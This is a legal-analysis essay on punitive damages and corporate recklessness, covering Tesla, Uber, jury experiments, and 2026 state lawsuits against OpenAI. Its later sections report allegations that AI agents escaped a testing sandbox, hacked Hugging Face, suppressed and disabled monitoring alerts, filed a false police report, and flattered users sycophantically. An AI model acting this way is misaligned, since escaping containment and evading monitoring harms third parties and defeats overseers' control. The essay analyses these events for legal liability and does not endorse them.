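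Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (quoted in Business Insurance, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). It also said that the punitive damages should be zero because it had shown no "reckless disregard for human life". Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

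Tesla's argument is strongest if one looks only at what it told drivers. Instructing people to watch the road and building in some reminders are precautions, which count against recklessness. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the 2016 crash and the NTSB's recommendation gave Tesla notice that its precautions were not enough. Tesla could still say that it sincerely thought the failures were rare, but that becomes less believable as a company learns of more of them.

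#### The appeal

The appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). In a brief supporting Tesla, filed in July 2026, the Chamber and other business groups argue that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. That would be a real extension of liability if the missing features were untried, but it is less troubling if a federal agency had already recommended them.

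The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues instead that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But jurors divide responsibility for a crash by comparing the parties, whereas they award punitive damages for how badly the defendant behaved. A defendant can behave very badly and still get the smaller share of responsibility if the other party also behaved very badly. The foundation does have a point about the size of the award, since it is harder to see why the less responsible party should pay so much.

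The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Tesla says that the parties agreed to such a limit before trial. The result depends on which figure one multiplies:

3 × $129 million = $387 million (all the compensation)

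3 × $43 million = $129 million (Tesla's share)

A limit of $387 million would leave the award untouched. The lower limit would bring Tesla's total down to about $172 million.

Other plaintiffs may never get a verdict. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported that Tesla reached a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a 2023 crash in California, in which the driver of a Model S on Autopilot died when the car hit a parked fire truck. The judge had allowed a claim that Tesla fraudulently misrepresented what Autopilot could do to proceed. Settlements compensate families, but they prevent courts from deciding what a company knew, as happened with Uber.

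### Why the outcomes differed

| | Uber | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | A prosecutor, before any trial | A civil jury, and then the trial judge |
| What would a finding against the firm have required? | A crime, such as reckless or negligent homicide | A defective product or inadequate warning for compensation, and gross negligence for punitive damages |
| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not for compensation, clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages |
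| Quality of the warning | An insider's email to the head of the unit, five days before the crash | Earlier crashes and a public recommendation, over about three years |
| Who was supervising? | A trained employee whom the company could watch on video | A customer |
| What happened to the supervisor? | Guilty plea to endangerment | 67 percent of the fault |

The warnings alone don't explain the difference. Miller's email was in some ways the stronger evidence, because it came from an expert insider, reached the person in charge and asked for a specific remedy. A civil jury that saw it and the records of 18 drivers caught with phones might well have found Uber grossly negligent. A prosecutor who had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a named Tesla executive understood the danger might have declined to bring charges.

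One advantage of the Tesla plaintiffs' evidence was that the events they relied on had accumulated over years, which gave the company ample time to respond. If the evidence is a single email, even a strong one, the firm can still say it was about to look into the problem.

### The human who was meant to supervise

McGee's carelessness reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed by about $86 million, but it did not reduce the punitive damages. Vasquez was Uber's employee, so in a civil suit Uber would probably have had to pay for any share of the fault that jurors assigned to her. A company therefore has less to gain in civil court by blaming an employee who was supervising the system than by blaming a customer who was doing so.

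Blaming the employee helps a company more in criminal law. Under the Code's rule, a backup driver is far too junior for her recklessness to count as the company's. The federal rule has no such limit, but a prosecutor would still have to show that she was acting partly for Uber's benefit, which was true of her driving but hardly of her watching television.

A supervisor's failure should excuse a firm less when the firm could have foreseen it. The NTSB's report on Herzberg's death reviews research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. A supervisor whose system fails only once a month learns that she can look away, which she wouldn't if it failed every ten minutes. Improving the software may therefore make the human a worse safeguard.

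This affects both parts of recklessness. A firm that doesn't know about the research may sincerely believe that its supervisors will catch most errors, which would make it negligent at worst under the Code. A firm that has read the research, or has dismissed nine drivers for using their phones, knows that some supervisors will not be watching when the system fails. It can still argue that the remaining risk is small or that it has added other protections. After the crash, for example, Uber installed cameras that alerted both the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds.

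## Do jurors punish firms for having studied the risk?

Uber checked some of its in-car videos and found 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule. A company that never checked would have created the same danger on the road but less evidence against itself. The economist Kip Viscusi argues that American juries make this problem worse by punishing companies for weighing safety against cost, even when the companies do so sensibly.

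Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) opens with a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors. Six people had suffered severe burns when a drunk driver hit their Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The plaintiffs had a 1973 memo in which the engineer Edward Ivey valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing every fuel-fed fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car.

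Ivey's figure for a life resembled what courts paid bereaved families, which mostly replaces lost income. Economists instead use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people accept for running small risks. If workers take an extra $910 a year to face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, put the value at about $7 million around the time of the Malibu trial. He assumed 55 preventable deaths among five million new cars a year:

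(55 × $7 million) ÷ 5 million = $77 per car

On that basis GM should have moved the tank, so the jurors had good reason to condemn its decision. The verdict therefore does not show whether they would have spared a company that had done the calculation properly.

### The carmaker experiment

Viscusi tested this by surveying 489 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 a car. The company had kept the old design but had since changed it, and courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of the company's analysis. After reading standard instructions on punitive damages, each person decided whether to award them and how much. In a follow-up study, Viscusi (2002) tested two more versions on another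 206 people.

| What the company had done | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the sum the courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the federal highway safety agency's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: a staff engineer's analysis that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
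| Sequel: analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to safer cars | 76% | $1 million |

The company that used the government's method fared worst. Viscusi guesses that the $3 million acted as an anchor, and that jurors thought they had to exceed it to make the company value safety more. Robert MacCoun, who studies jury behavior, replied in *The Costs and Benefits of Letting Juries Punish Corporations* that the result should surprise no one after the outcry over the Pinto.

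It is less clear that the jurors objected to the analysis itself. The company in the first row thought there might be some risk but "did not believe it would be significant". The companies in the next two rows expected ten deaths and went ahead. A juror applying the conscious disregard standard would treat them more harshly because they knew more. The experiment therefore can't separate punishment for studying a risk from punishment for knowingly running it. The 85 percent in the first row is harder to defend. On the facts given, that company was not aware of any substantial risk, so it looks negligent at most, and punitive damages are not normally available for negligence.

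Nor was the analysis in the third row obviously sound. The benefit of preventing ten deaths depends on the value of a life:

10 × $3 million = $30 million (the agency's figure)

10 × $7 million = $70 million (Viscusi's later estimate for the period)

The new design cost $40 million, so the company was right to reject it on the first figure but wrong on the second. Jurors who felt that the company had undervalued its customers could cite Viscusi. But that doesn't explain why they punished it more than the company that had used $800,000, a less accurate figure. Anchoring is still the best available explanation for that difference.

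In the last row, the median award fell back to $1 million when the company could show that its other studies had led to stronger doors and better stability controls. The share favoring punishment also fell, from 85 to 76 percent, but each group in the sequel had only about a hundred people, so that drop could be due to chance.

### Judging the risk after the accident

Jurors read a firm's analysis only after somebody has been hurt. Knowing that an event happened tends to make people think it was more likely beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias matters particularly for recklessness, because jurors who overestimate how obvious the danger was may conclude that the firm must have seen it.

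Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, tested whether knowing about an accident changes how people judge a company. Participants watched a video about a railway that federal safety officials had ordered to stop using a hazardous stretch of track. A third of them knew of no accident and decided whether the company should have to obey. The rest learned that a train had derailed and polluted a river, and decided whether the company owed punitive damages. *What Juries Can't Do Well* (Hastie and Viscusi, 1998) reports the same data for 277 people. Of those who knew of no accident, 33 percent decided against the railway, compared with 67 percent of those who knew of the derailment. Among 95 state judges who did the same exercise, the figures were 15 and 25 percent.

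Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, found a similar gap in an earlier experiment. They asked students whether a city should pay for a drawbridge operator in winter. Some 24 percent of those deciding in advance would have hired one, but 57 percent of those who knew that a barge had hit the bridge thought the city should have. A judge's warning about hindsight made no difference.

Richard Lempert, a law professor and sociologist who obtained the railway study's materials, thought its figures were unreliable. Lempert (1999) noted in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that the researchers had asked half the participants to answer as ordinary citizens. Among those told to act as jurors, the rise was from 37 to 59 percent. The participants judging before the accident had also read different facts from those judging afterward. They were told that most derailments do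 little damage and that a typical train of a hundred cars had only one tank of detergent, the cargo that later poisoned the river. Those judging afterward were not told this, but did learn that the railway had already been found negligent. These differences would have widened the gap between the two groups' answers even without hindsight bias.

Lempert also compared the participants' estimates of how likely a serious accident was. The mock jurors' average rose from 37 percent in advance to 56 percent afterward, and the judges' from 20 to 36 percent. The judges' estimates moved almost as far as the jurors', and further in proportion. A stricter idea of recklessness seems to have protected the judges, since they were much less willing to punish a company for a risk of a given size.

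Hastie and Viscusi replied in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (2002) that the comparison between judges and jurors was fair because both had seen identical materials. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of either group's shift was due to hindsight. Lempert accepted that jurors probably have the bias. The 22-point rise among those acting as jurors is best read as a mixture of hindsight and differences in what people were told.

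A more troubling result suggests that jurors may not weigh costs against risks. Some participants learned that the spill had caused $24 million of damage, and others that it had caused $240,000. The repairs would have cost $2.3 million. Under Learned Hand's formula, the smaller loss could not have justified the repairs even if the accident had been certain. Yet 66 percent of the people who read about the smaller loss would have punished the railway, compared with 68 percent of those who read about the larger one.

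The instructions may have added to the confusion. They first required the railway to have been "subjectively conscious" of a grave danger, as the Model Penal Code would. They then made it enough that the railway knew facts that would reveal the danger to any reasonable person, which is closer to section 500 of the Restatement. A participant who believed the railway had been unaware of the danger could have found support for either verdict.

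### What a mock jury leaves out

The railway video lasted fifteen minutes, while real jurors may listen to witnesses for weeks, including the defendant's engineers explaining what they knew and why they thought the design was acceptable. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, found that related experiments had given participants very little of the defense's case. In one, only two of the thirteen sentences describing the trial presented the company's side.

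The participants in the railway study did not deliberate, and the evidence on whether deliberation would have helped is mixed. In the experiment with the thirteen-sentence trial, more than 500 six-person juries discussed cases and set an award. Discussion usually raised the amount, and 27 percent of the juries awarded at least as much as their harshest member had wanted beforehand. Vidmar suspects this was because nearly all the available arguments favored the plaintiff. Another team staged a two-and-a-half-hour trial with actors and lawyers' speeches for both sides. One of its members told Vidmar that juries in that trial could be expected to award less than individuals deciding alone.

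Judges can also reduce or overturn an award. Vidmar and Mary Rose counted about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998, and slightly over 7 percent of them concerned defective products. At least half of the twenty largest awards they examined ended in a reduced payment or none. Viscusi himself reported in 1991 that plaintiffs in product cases collected only 29 percent of the punitive damages juries awarded them.

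It is also unclear whether judges would decide very differently in practice. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2001) found that state judges were less prone to errors about risk than mock jurors. But Vidmar describes a comparison of real trials in 45 large counties in 1996 that found no substantial difference between judges and juries in how often they awarded punitive damages or in the usual ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

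The funding of the railway research is another reason for caution. Exxon helped to pay for it while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and cited related work in its appeal. The flaws Lempert found in the study do not depend on who funded it. Lempert, who had written with Hastie before, vouched for Hastie's integrity and thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the study for its funding alone.

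### Would a firm be safer if it wrote less?

Companies do not need to trust these experiments to act on them. If their lawyers believe that jurors punish analysis, they will advise against writing it down. Viscusi suspects that this happened at General Motors. The company knew for years that the ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of position, cutting the power and possibly disabling the airbags. In 2007 it estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not begin one until 2014. By then it attributed thirteen deaths to the fault. Viscusi found no published sign that it had ever estimated how many people the switch would kill. Had it done so, even with its own low count and the Transportation Department's later value for a life, the answer would have favored a recall:

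13 × $9.1 million ≈ $118 million

GM told its staff in a confidential memo to avoid "judgment words" in reports, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". Officials classed the switch as a matter of customer "convenience". Viscusi concedes that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused any of this. A company may discourage talk of defects simply because recalls are expensive. The memo became public anyway as an exhibit to GM's 2014 settlement with the federal highway safety agency, and its list of words looked worse than most of the reports it was meant to tone down.

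A rule like GM's changes what people know as well as what plaintiffs can prove. If the rule keeps an executive from learning that a switch is deadly, he may be only negligent, but anyone who designed the rule to keep him ignorant may be reckless or willfully blind.

Not studying a risk protects a firm less than it seems to, even when the firm had no strategic reason for skipping the study. In Viscusi's experiment, 85 percent of people wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. Skipping the study can also be negligent in itself. Destroying a study is riskier than never commissioning one. If a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, and did so to deprive the other side of them, a federal judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable to that party. No such presumption applies to a study that never existed.

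The incentive to avoid analysis is strongest for a firm that expects to leave some of the danger in place. If the heater company's owner reads the engineer's report and fits the $5 switch, the report is his best evidence of care. Suppose he then writes a memo rejecting a fireproof casing because it would cost $400 per heater and prevent only another $50 of expected harm. His decision is reasonable under Hand's formula, and every manufacturer has to reject some precautions. But if a customer dies in a fire that the casing would have stopped, the family's lawyer can read jurors the price the company put on a life. Without the memo, the owner could hire an expert to make the same calculation for the trial, though it would be harder to prove that he had considered the casing at all.

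Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that developers of advanced AI have more to gain than to lose from documenting their safety work. They rely on research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear power companies and concluded that thorough records of how a company governs its risks can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of verdicts because it reflects what experienced people expect. Kierans and colleagues also want companies to record their "risk trade-off decisions and their rationale", the kind of document that raised awards in Viscusi's experiment. The two findings are compatible if jurors respond to what a company did with its analysis. Records of tests, changes and reasons over several years should help a defendant more than a single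 memo that puts a price on lives and recommends doing nothing.

### Legal protection for safety studies

American law already protects some of what a firm writes. Confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice are privileged, so an engineer's letter asking the company's counsel about liability may stay out of court. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the plaintiff's lawyer can still ask the engineer under oath how many heaters caught fire. A company also cannot hide an ordinary test report by copying it to the legal department.

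Viscusi would go further and let a company show the jury its analysis finding that a precaution cost more than it was worth, provided the company followed the federal government's methods and used the Transportation Department's value for a life. The plaintiff could not introduce the analysis separately. The company would have no protection if the analysis favored the precaution and the company still left it out. A bolder version of the proposal would have the department review and approve such studies in advance.

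The proposal protects honest trade-offs without sheltering a firm that ignored its own results. At the $9.1 million per life that Viscusi used in 2015, preventing ten deaths would be worth $91 million, so his imaginary carmaker would lose its protection if it rejected a $40 million change that would prevent them. But the company writes the analysis, so a firm that underestimates the number of deaths can make almost any precaution look too expensive, and the plaintiff could not use the document to show that the firm had known about the danger. Review by regulators would reduce that problem, but only for risks that outsiders can estimate. For a new product with no accident record, the company's guess about the probability of harm may decide the result, and a court would have little basis for judging whether the guess was honest.

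## What do the lawsuits against AI developers allege?

Lawyers who sue an AI developer usually haven't seen its internal analyses when they draft the complaint, so they rely on press reports, former employees and the firm's own publications to allege what its executives knew. Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June 2026 over harm to users and to people whom users attacked. California sued the company in November over cyberattacks that its models carried out during testing. Both states allege that OpenAI went ahead despite known dangers, but they word their complaints so that they can also win by proving less than that.

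A complaint contains allegations, which the plaintiff has yet to prove. An admission is a statement by the defendant that the plaintiff can use against it, and a finding is what a judge or jury decides after hearing the evidence. California makes all of its factual claims "based on information and belief", meaning its lawyers believe them but don't claim first-hand knowledge. Florida does the same for everything except the defendants' public statements.

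### Florida's two negligence counts

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names several OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman as defendants. Count V, for ordinary negligence, alleges that the defendants owed a duty of care and breached it by designing an unsafe product, testing it inadequately and failing to warn of its risks. Florida does not mention in this count what the defendants knew, and an ordinary negligence claim does not require it to.

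Count VI, for gross negligence, alleges that the defendants had a heightened duty because of the danger of addiction, suicide and violence. It also alleges that they "were aware, or should have been aware" of the great danger and carried on for profit "in reckless disregard" of the injuries. Its wording then follows Florida's statutory test of conscious disregard or indifference. Florida "reserves the right" to seek punitive damages on this count but not on Count V. It probably uses that phrase because state law doesn't let a plaintiff claim punitive damages until it has shown the judge some evidence for them, although the complaint's closing list of remedies already includes them.

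Florida alleges that Altman was "aware, or should have been aware" of the danger, which pleads both recklessness and negligence. Lawyers may plead alternatives, and doing so is sensible when the defendant holds the relevant emails. But only actual awareness clearly supports Count VI. If jurors found only that Altman should have been aware of the danger, Florida would have proved little more than Count V, and would have to argue that his failure to notice amounted to "indifference".

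In the same paragraph, Florida also uses a narrower phrase, "circumstances that should have made them aware". This wording is close to section 500 of the Restatement, which covers the owner who had scorched heaters in his cupboard but not the one who only skipped the test. To rely on this wording, Florida must show which facts OpenAI's leaders had.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier was less guarded when he announced the suit. He said that OpenAI and Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", which implies that they received them.

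Florida could win a great deal of money without proving that anyone was aware of anything. Four of its ten counts rest on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation. The Act counts a violation as willful even if the company merely should have realized that it was deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly, so a word that suggests deliberate wrongdoing here includes negligence. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of just 100,000 of them, the maximum penalty would be:

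100,000 × $10,000 = $1 billion

How a court would actually count violations is uncertain.

### The launch of GPT-4o

Florida's main example of recklessness is the release of GPT-4o. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release a new model that spring, and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. A safety evaluation that should have taken months allegedly took one week. When safety staff demanded more time, Altman allegedly "personally overruled them". An employee later told reporters that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks before each release, allegedly admitted that the testing had been "squeezed". The complaint cites a news article for the employee's remark but no source for the claim that Altman overruled staff.

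If these allegations are true, Altman knew that the testing was short and that competent people wanted more of it, so he resembles the heater owners who shipped without running the overheating test. But the request for more time didn't show that GPT-4o was dangerous, and Florida doesn't allege that anyone told him it would encourage suicide. Whether he was negligent or reckless therefore depends on what he thought the missing tests might show. If he believed that GPT-4o was about as safe as earlier models, he was at most negligent. He was reckless if he suspected that it might badly hurt people, understood that risk to be substantial, and chose to launch before Google rather than find out. His alleged reason for hurrying would make the risk hard to justify, since the public gains little from getting a chatbot a few weeks earlier.

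Florida also doesn't clearly connect the rushed testing to the deaths. It says the team that complained of being rushed evaluated catastrophic risks, a category that doesn't obviously include a chatbot's conversations with a depressed teenager. The feature Florida blames most is sycophancy, the model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Florida alleges in one paragraph that OpenAI rolled this feature out in 2025, and in another that GPT-4o introduced it. If a 2025 update caused the harm, more testing in the spring of 2024 would not have caught it, and Florida would need evidence about how OpenAI tested the update. A longer evaluation in 2024 might still have shown how the original model responded to people in despair.

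OpenAI's position weakens over time. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine sued, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the 16-year-old plan his suicide. After that, no executive could plausibly claim never to have considered this possibility. Executives could still say they thought such cases were very rare or that new safeguards had dealt with them. Keeping a product on the market is also a decision, so a jury can ask what the firm knew each time it made that decision. Florida would have a better argument for conscious disregard if it separated harm before the first reports from harm after them.

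### General fears and particular harms

A section of Florida's complaint is headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them". Much of the section's evidence is remarks about catastrophe. In 2015 Altman said AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He has also said he keeps guns, gold and gas masks, and has land in Big Sur he could fly to. In a later count, Florida alleges that the defendants knew ChatGPT could cause "the extinction of humanity" and released it anyway.

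These remarks are poor evidence that Altman was aware of the harm that occurred. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is generally not reckless about a result outside the risk he was aware of. Someone can fear that a future machine will wipe out humanity without noticing that a present-day chatbot might help a lonely teenager to die. Florida could reply that both harms are deaths, and that a defendant need not foresee the particular victim. The drunk driver in Colorado, for example, did not know that there were children in the car he hit. But he knew that his driving that night endangered other people on the road, whereas Altman was talking about a technology that did not yet exist, years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

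Treating general fears as awareness of every specific danger would also make an executive who warned the public about AI easier to convict than one who kept quiet, even if neither had thought about suicide. The remarks are still relevant in a more limited way. Anyone who believes a technology could be catastrophic has an especially good reason to test it, so a decision to cut testing short looks more careless.

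One of the remarks Florida quotes may help the defense. On the day Raine died, Altman said on stage that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida answers that the stakes were not low. Even if Florida is right, the remark suggests that Altman believed they were low. Under the Code, an honest belief that a danger is small counts against recklessness even when the belief is wrong.

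Florida also has more specific evidence. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that unsafe requests could lead the model to give "advice on committing crimes". Florida alleges that before the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, ChatGPT told the gunman what kinds of shooting attract national coverage and how his pistol worked. OpenAI had described roughly this kind of danger two years earlier, but that does not show it knew the danger was likely.

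| Evidence Florida cites | Danger it concerned | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2015 remark | The end of the world | His own words |
| OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 | Advice on committing crimes | OpenAI's own words |
| Safety staff's request for more time in 2024 | Flaws that nobody had yet identified | Allegation |
| A 2024 post by Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Neglect of safety in general | A departing employee's opinion |
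| OpenAI's April 2025 post about sycophancy in GPT-4o | Replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" | OpenAI's own words |

Only the last item describes the behavior that Florida blames for many of the injuries. OpenAI published that item on April 29, 2025, after Raine's death earlier that month, so it would be much stronger evidence in the case of someone the model harmed later that year.

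### California and the attack on Hugging Face

General warnings matter more in California's case because they match the harm more closely. Florida's complaint also quotes Altman explaining why people should be nervous about AI, and one of his two examples is an AI "that could hack into computer systems". OpenAI's models hacked into computer systems in July 2026.

There is little dispute that the attack happened, because OpenAI itself announced it on July 21. Its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a sandbox, a supposedly isolated testing environment. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

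The dispute is over what OpenAI knew beforehand. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Under the Code, a person who ignores a sign may be reckless because they have seen it, while a person who misses it is at most negligent. Like Florida, California has pleaded both.

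OpenAI has said publicly that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face informed it. This account would embarrass a company that had promised constant oversight, but it suggests that those in charge missed the attack rather than watching it and letting it continue.

California has a better argument for recklessness in OpenAI's earlier decision to run the tests. The state alleges that the company knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately removed protections included in its public versions, and tested the models in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. If one senior person knew all of this and approved the tests, that person disregarded the risk then, whether or not anyone noticed the escape. If different people knew different parts, California would face the same difficulty that a prosecutor would have faced over Uber's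 test cars.

OpenAI may have had a good reason to remove the protections, since researchers can't measure how dangerous a model is while safeguards restrict what it does. That reason would justify the experiment but not a weak sandbox, because testing a model without those protections requires stronger containment.

The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, one of these policies was the continuous monitoring called for in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. If managers knew this monitoring was missing, the failure is harder to call an innocent oversight, because the company had written the precaution for this very danger.

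#### More than eighty losses of control

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI did admit this, the state should have little trouble proving the number.

When OpenAI learned of the 80 incidents matters more than how many there were. The state itself says that OpenAI and outsiders have identified similar attacks since July. If the company found most of the 80 by reviewing its records afterward, they are evidence of poor monitoring but don't show what it knew before the attack on Hugging Face. If managers had known of even three or four serious escapes in June and kept testing in the same sandbox, it would be hard to call their conduct anything but conscious disregard.

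Some of California's other evidence came later. Boone writes that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures can't show what anyone thought in July. But they would be very damaging if a similar attack happened now, because OpenAI could no longer say it had trusted its monitoring.

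#### Why California need not prove recklessness

California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither claim requires proof of recklessness. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including statements likely to mislead the public, even if the speaker believed them. A nuisance claim is mainly about whether the defendant's activity seriously and unreasonably interferes with public safety. A win for the state would therefore not by itself establish whether OpenAI recklessly ignored warning signs or simply missed them.

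Awareness could still affect the remedy, because the statute tells judges to consider willfulness when they set civil penalties. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. There are two named defendants, so if the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be:

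80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That is very little for a company that Florida values at more than $850 billion. The total would be far larger if the judge counted every misleading statement to every customer. California is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the allegedly unlawful practices and change how it tests its models. Those orders could cost the company much more than the penalties.

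### What the other suits add

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The eight suits are therefore not independent evidence about what OpenAI knew.

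According to Bernard and Hendrix's summary, the states rely on whistleblowers who indicated that OpenAI "should be aware" of its products' dangers and was rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. As in Florida, this is stronger evidence that the company hurried than that it was warned about a specific defect. Iowa has gone furthest beyond consumer protection by adding a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

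People who say that ChatGPT injured them or killed their relatives have also sued. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, and other lawyers had filed sixteen such complaints in California's state courts by mid-October 2026. One of the earlier complaints, Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025), alleges that Altman "personally directed the reckless strategy" of putting a rushed release ahead of vulnerable users' safety. Naming him avoids a dispute over whether the person at fault was a managing agent.

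Some plaintiffs do not claim gross negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over the death of Alice Carrier, instead lists claims for strict liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, among others. A gross negligence claim would add little in California, where strict liability allows compensation for a defective product without proof of fault and punitive damages depend on malice.

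Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a stalking victim's more pointed allegation that OpenAI knew a particular user was dangerous. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts. A warning about one named person is far more specific than a complaint about the company's culture, and it makes the appropriate response clearer. If she can prove that someone with the power to suspend the account received and understood such a warning, jurors won't have to infer awareness from an executive's speeches. But the recipient may have been a junior reviewer, whose knowledge would not support punitive damages against the company in California.

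### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI replied to California that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack to deal with misaligned behavior, in which a model departs from the company's instructions or goals. According to Smalley, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents.

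None of this can show what OpenAI knew before July. It is more relevant to the injunction California wants, because a judge may see less need to order changes that a company has already made. California disputes that OpenAI has been open, alleging that it answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information and redacted messages.

The company also said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several nonprofit groups filed together, gives this some support. It names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, and alleges that their agents attempted or carried out many other intrusions. In one example, an agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint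 cites a news story that attributes the report to an Anthropic model.

If other laboratories had the same problem, that may help or hurt OpenAI, depending on when they discovered it. If all of them were surprised in the summer of 2026, OpenAI can argue that a reasonable developer would not have foreseen the attack. If they had been discussing escapes for a year, the shared problem suggests that OpenAI knew of the risk and accepted it. Following a practice is not a complete defense to negligence, even when the whole industry follows it. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although hardly any tug company supplied radios.

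In cases about violence, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen what other people would do. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in moving to dismiss a suit over the Florida State shooting, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that would have prevented the attack.

The first of these arguments is a weaker reply to an allegation of recklessness than it sounds, because recklessness doesn't require knowledge of a particular plan. Awareness of a substantial risk that some user will get help with a killing is enough, and with so many users, even a rare event is likely to happen to somebody. But jurors would have to consider how much ChatGPT's answers added to what the man could have found elsewhere. If the argument about duty succeeds, it ends the case regardless of what OpenAI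 knew, because negligence, whether gross or ordinary, requires a duty.

In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii reports that OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss his case because regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. This argument doesn't depend on the company's state of mind. It is a plausible objection to a judge redesigning an industry, but less persuasive against an ordinary claim for compensation. Courts decided cases about dangerous machines long before legislatures wrote safety codes for them.

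### From allegation to ruling

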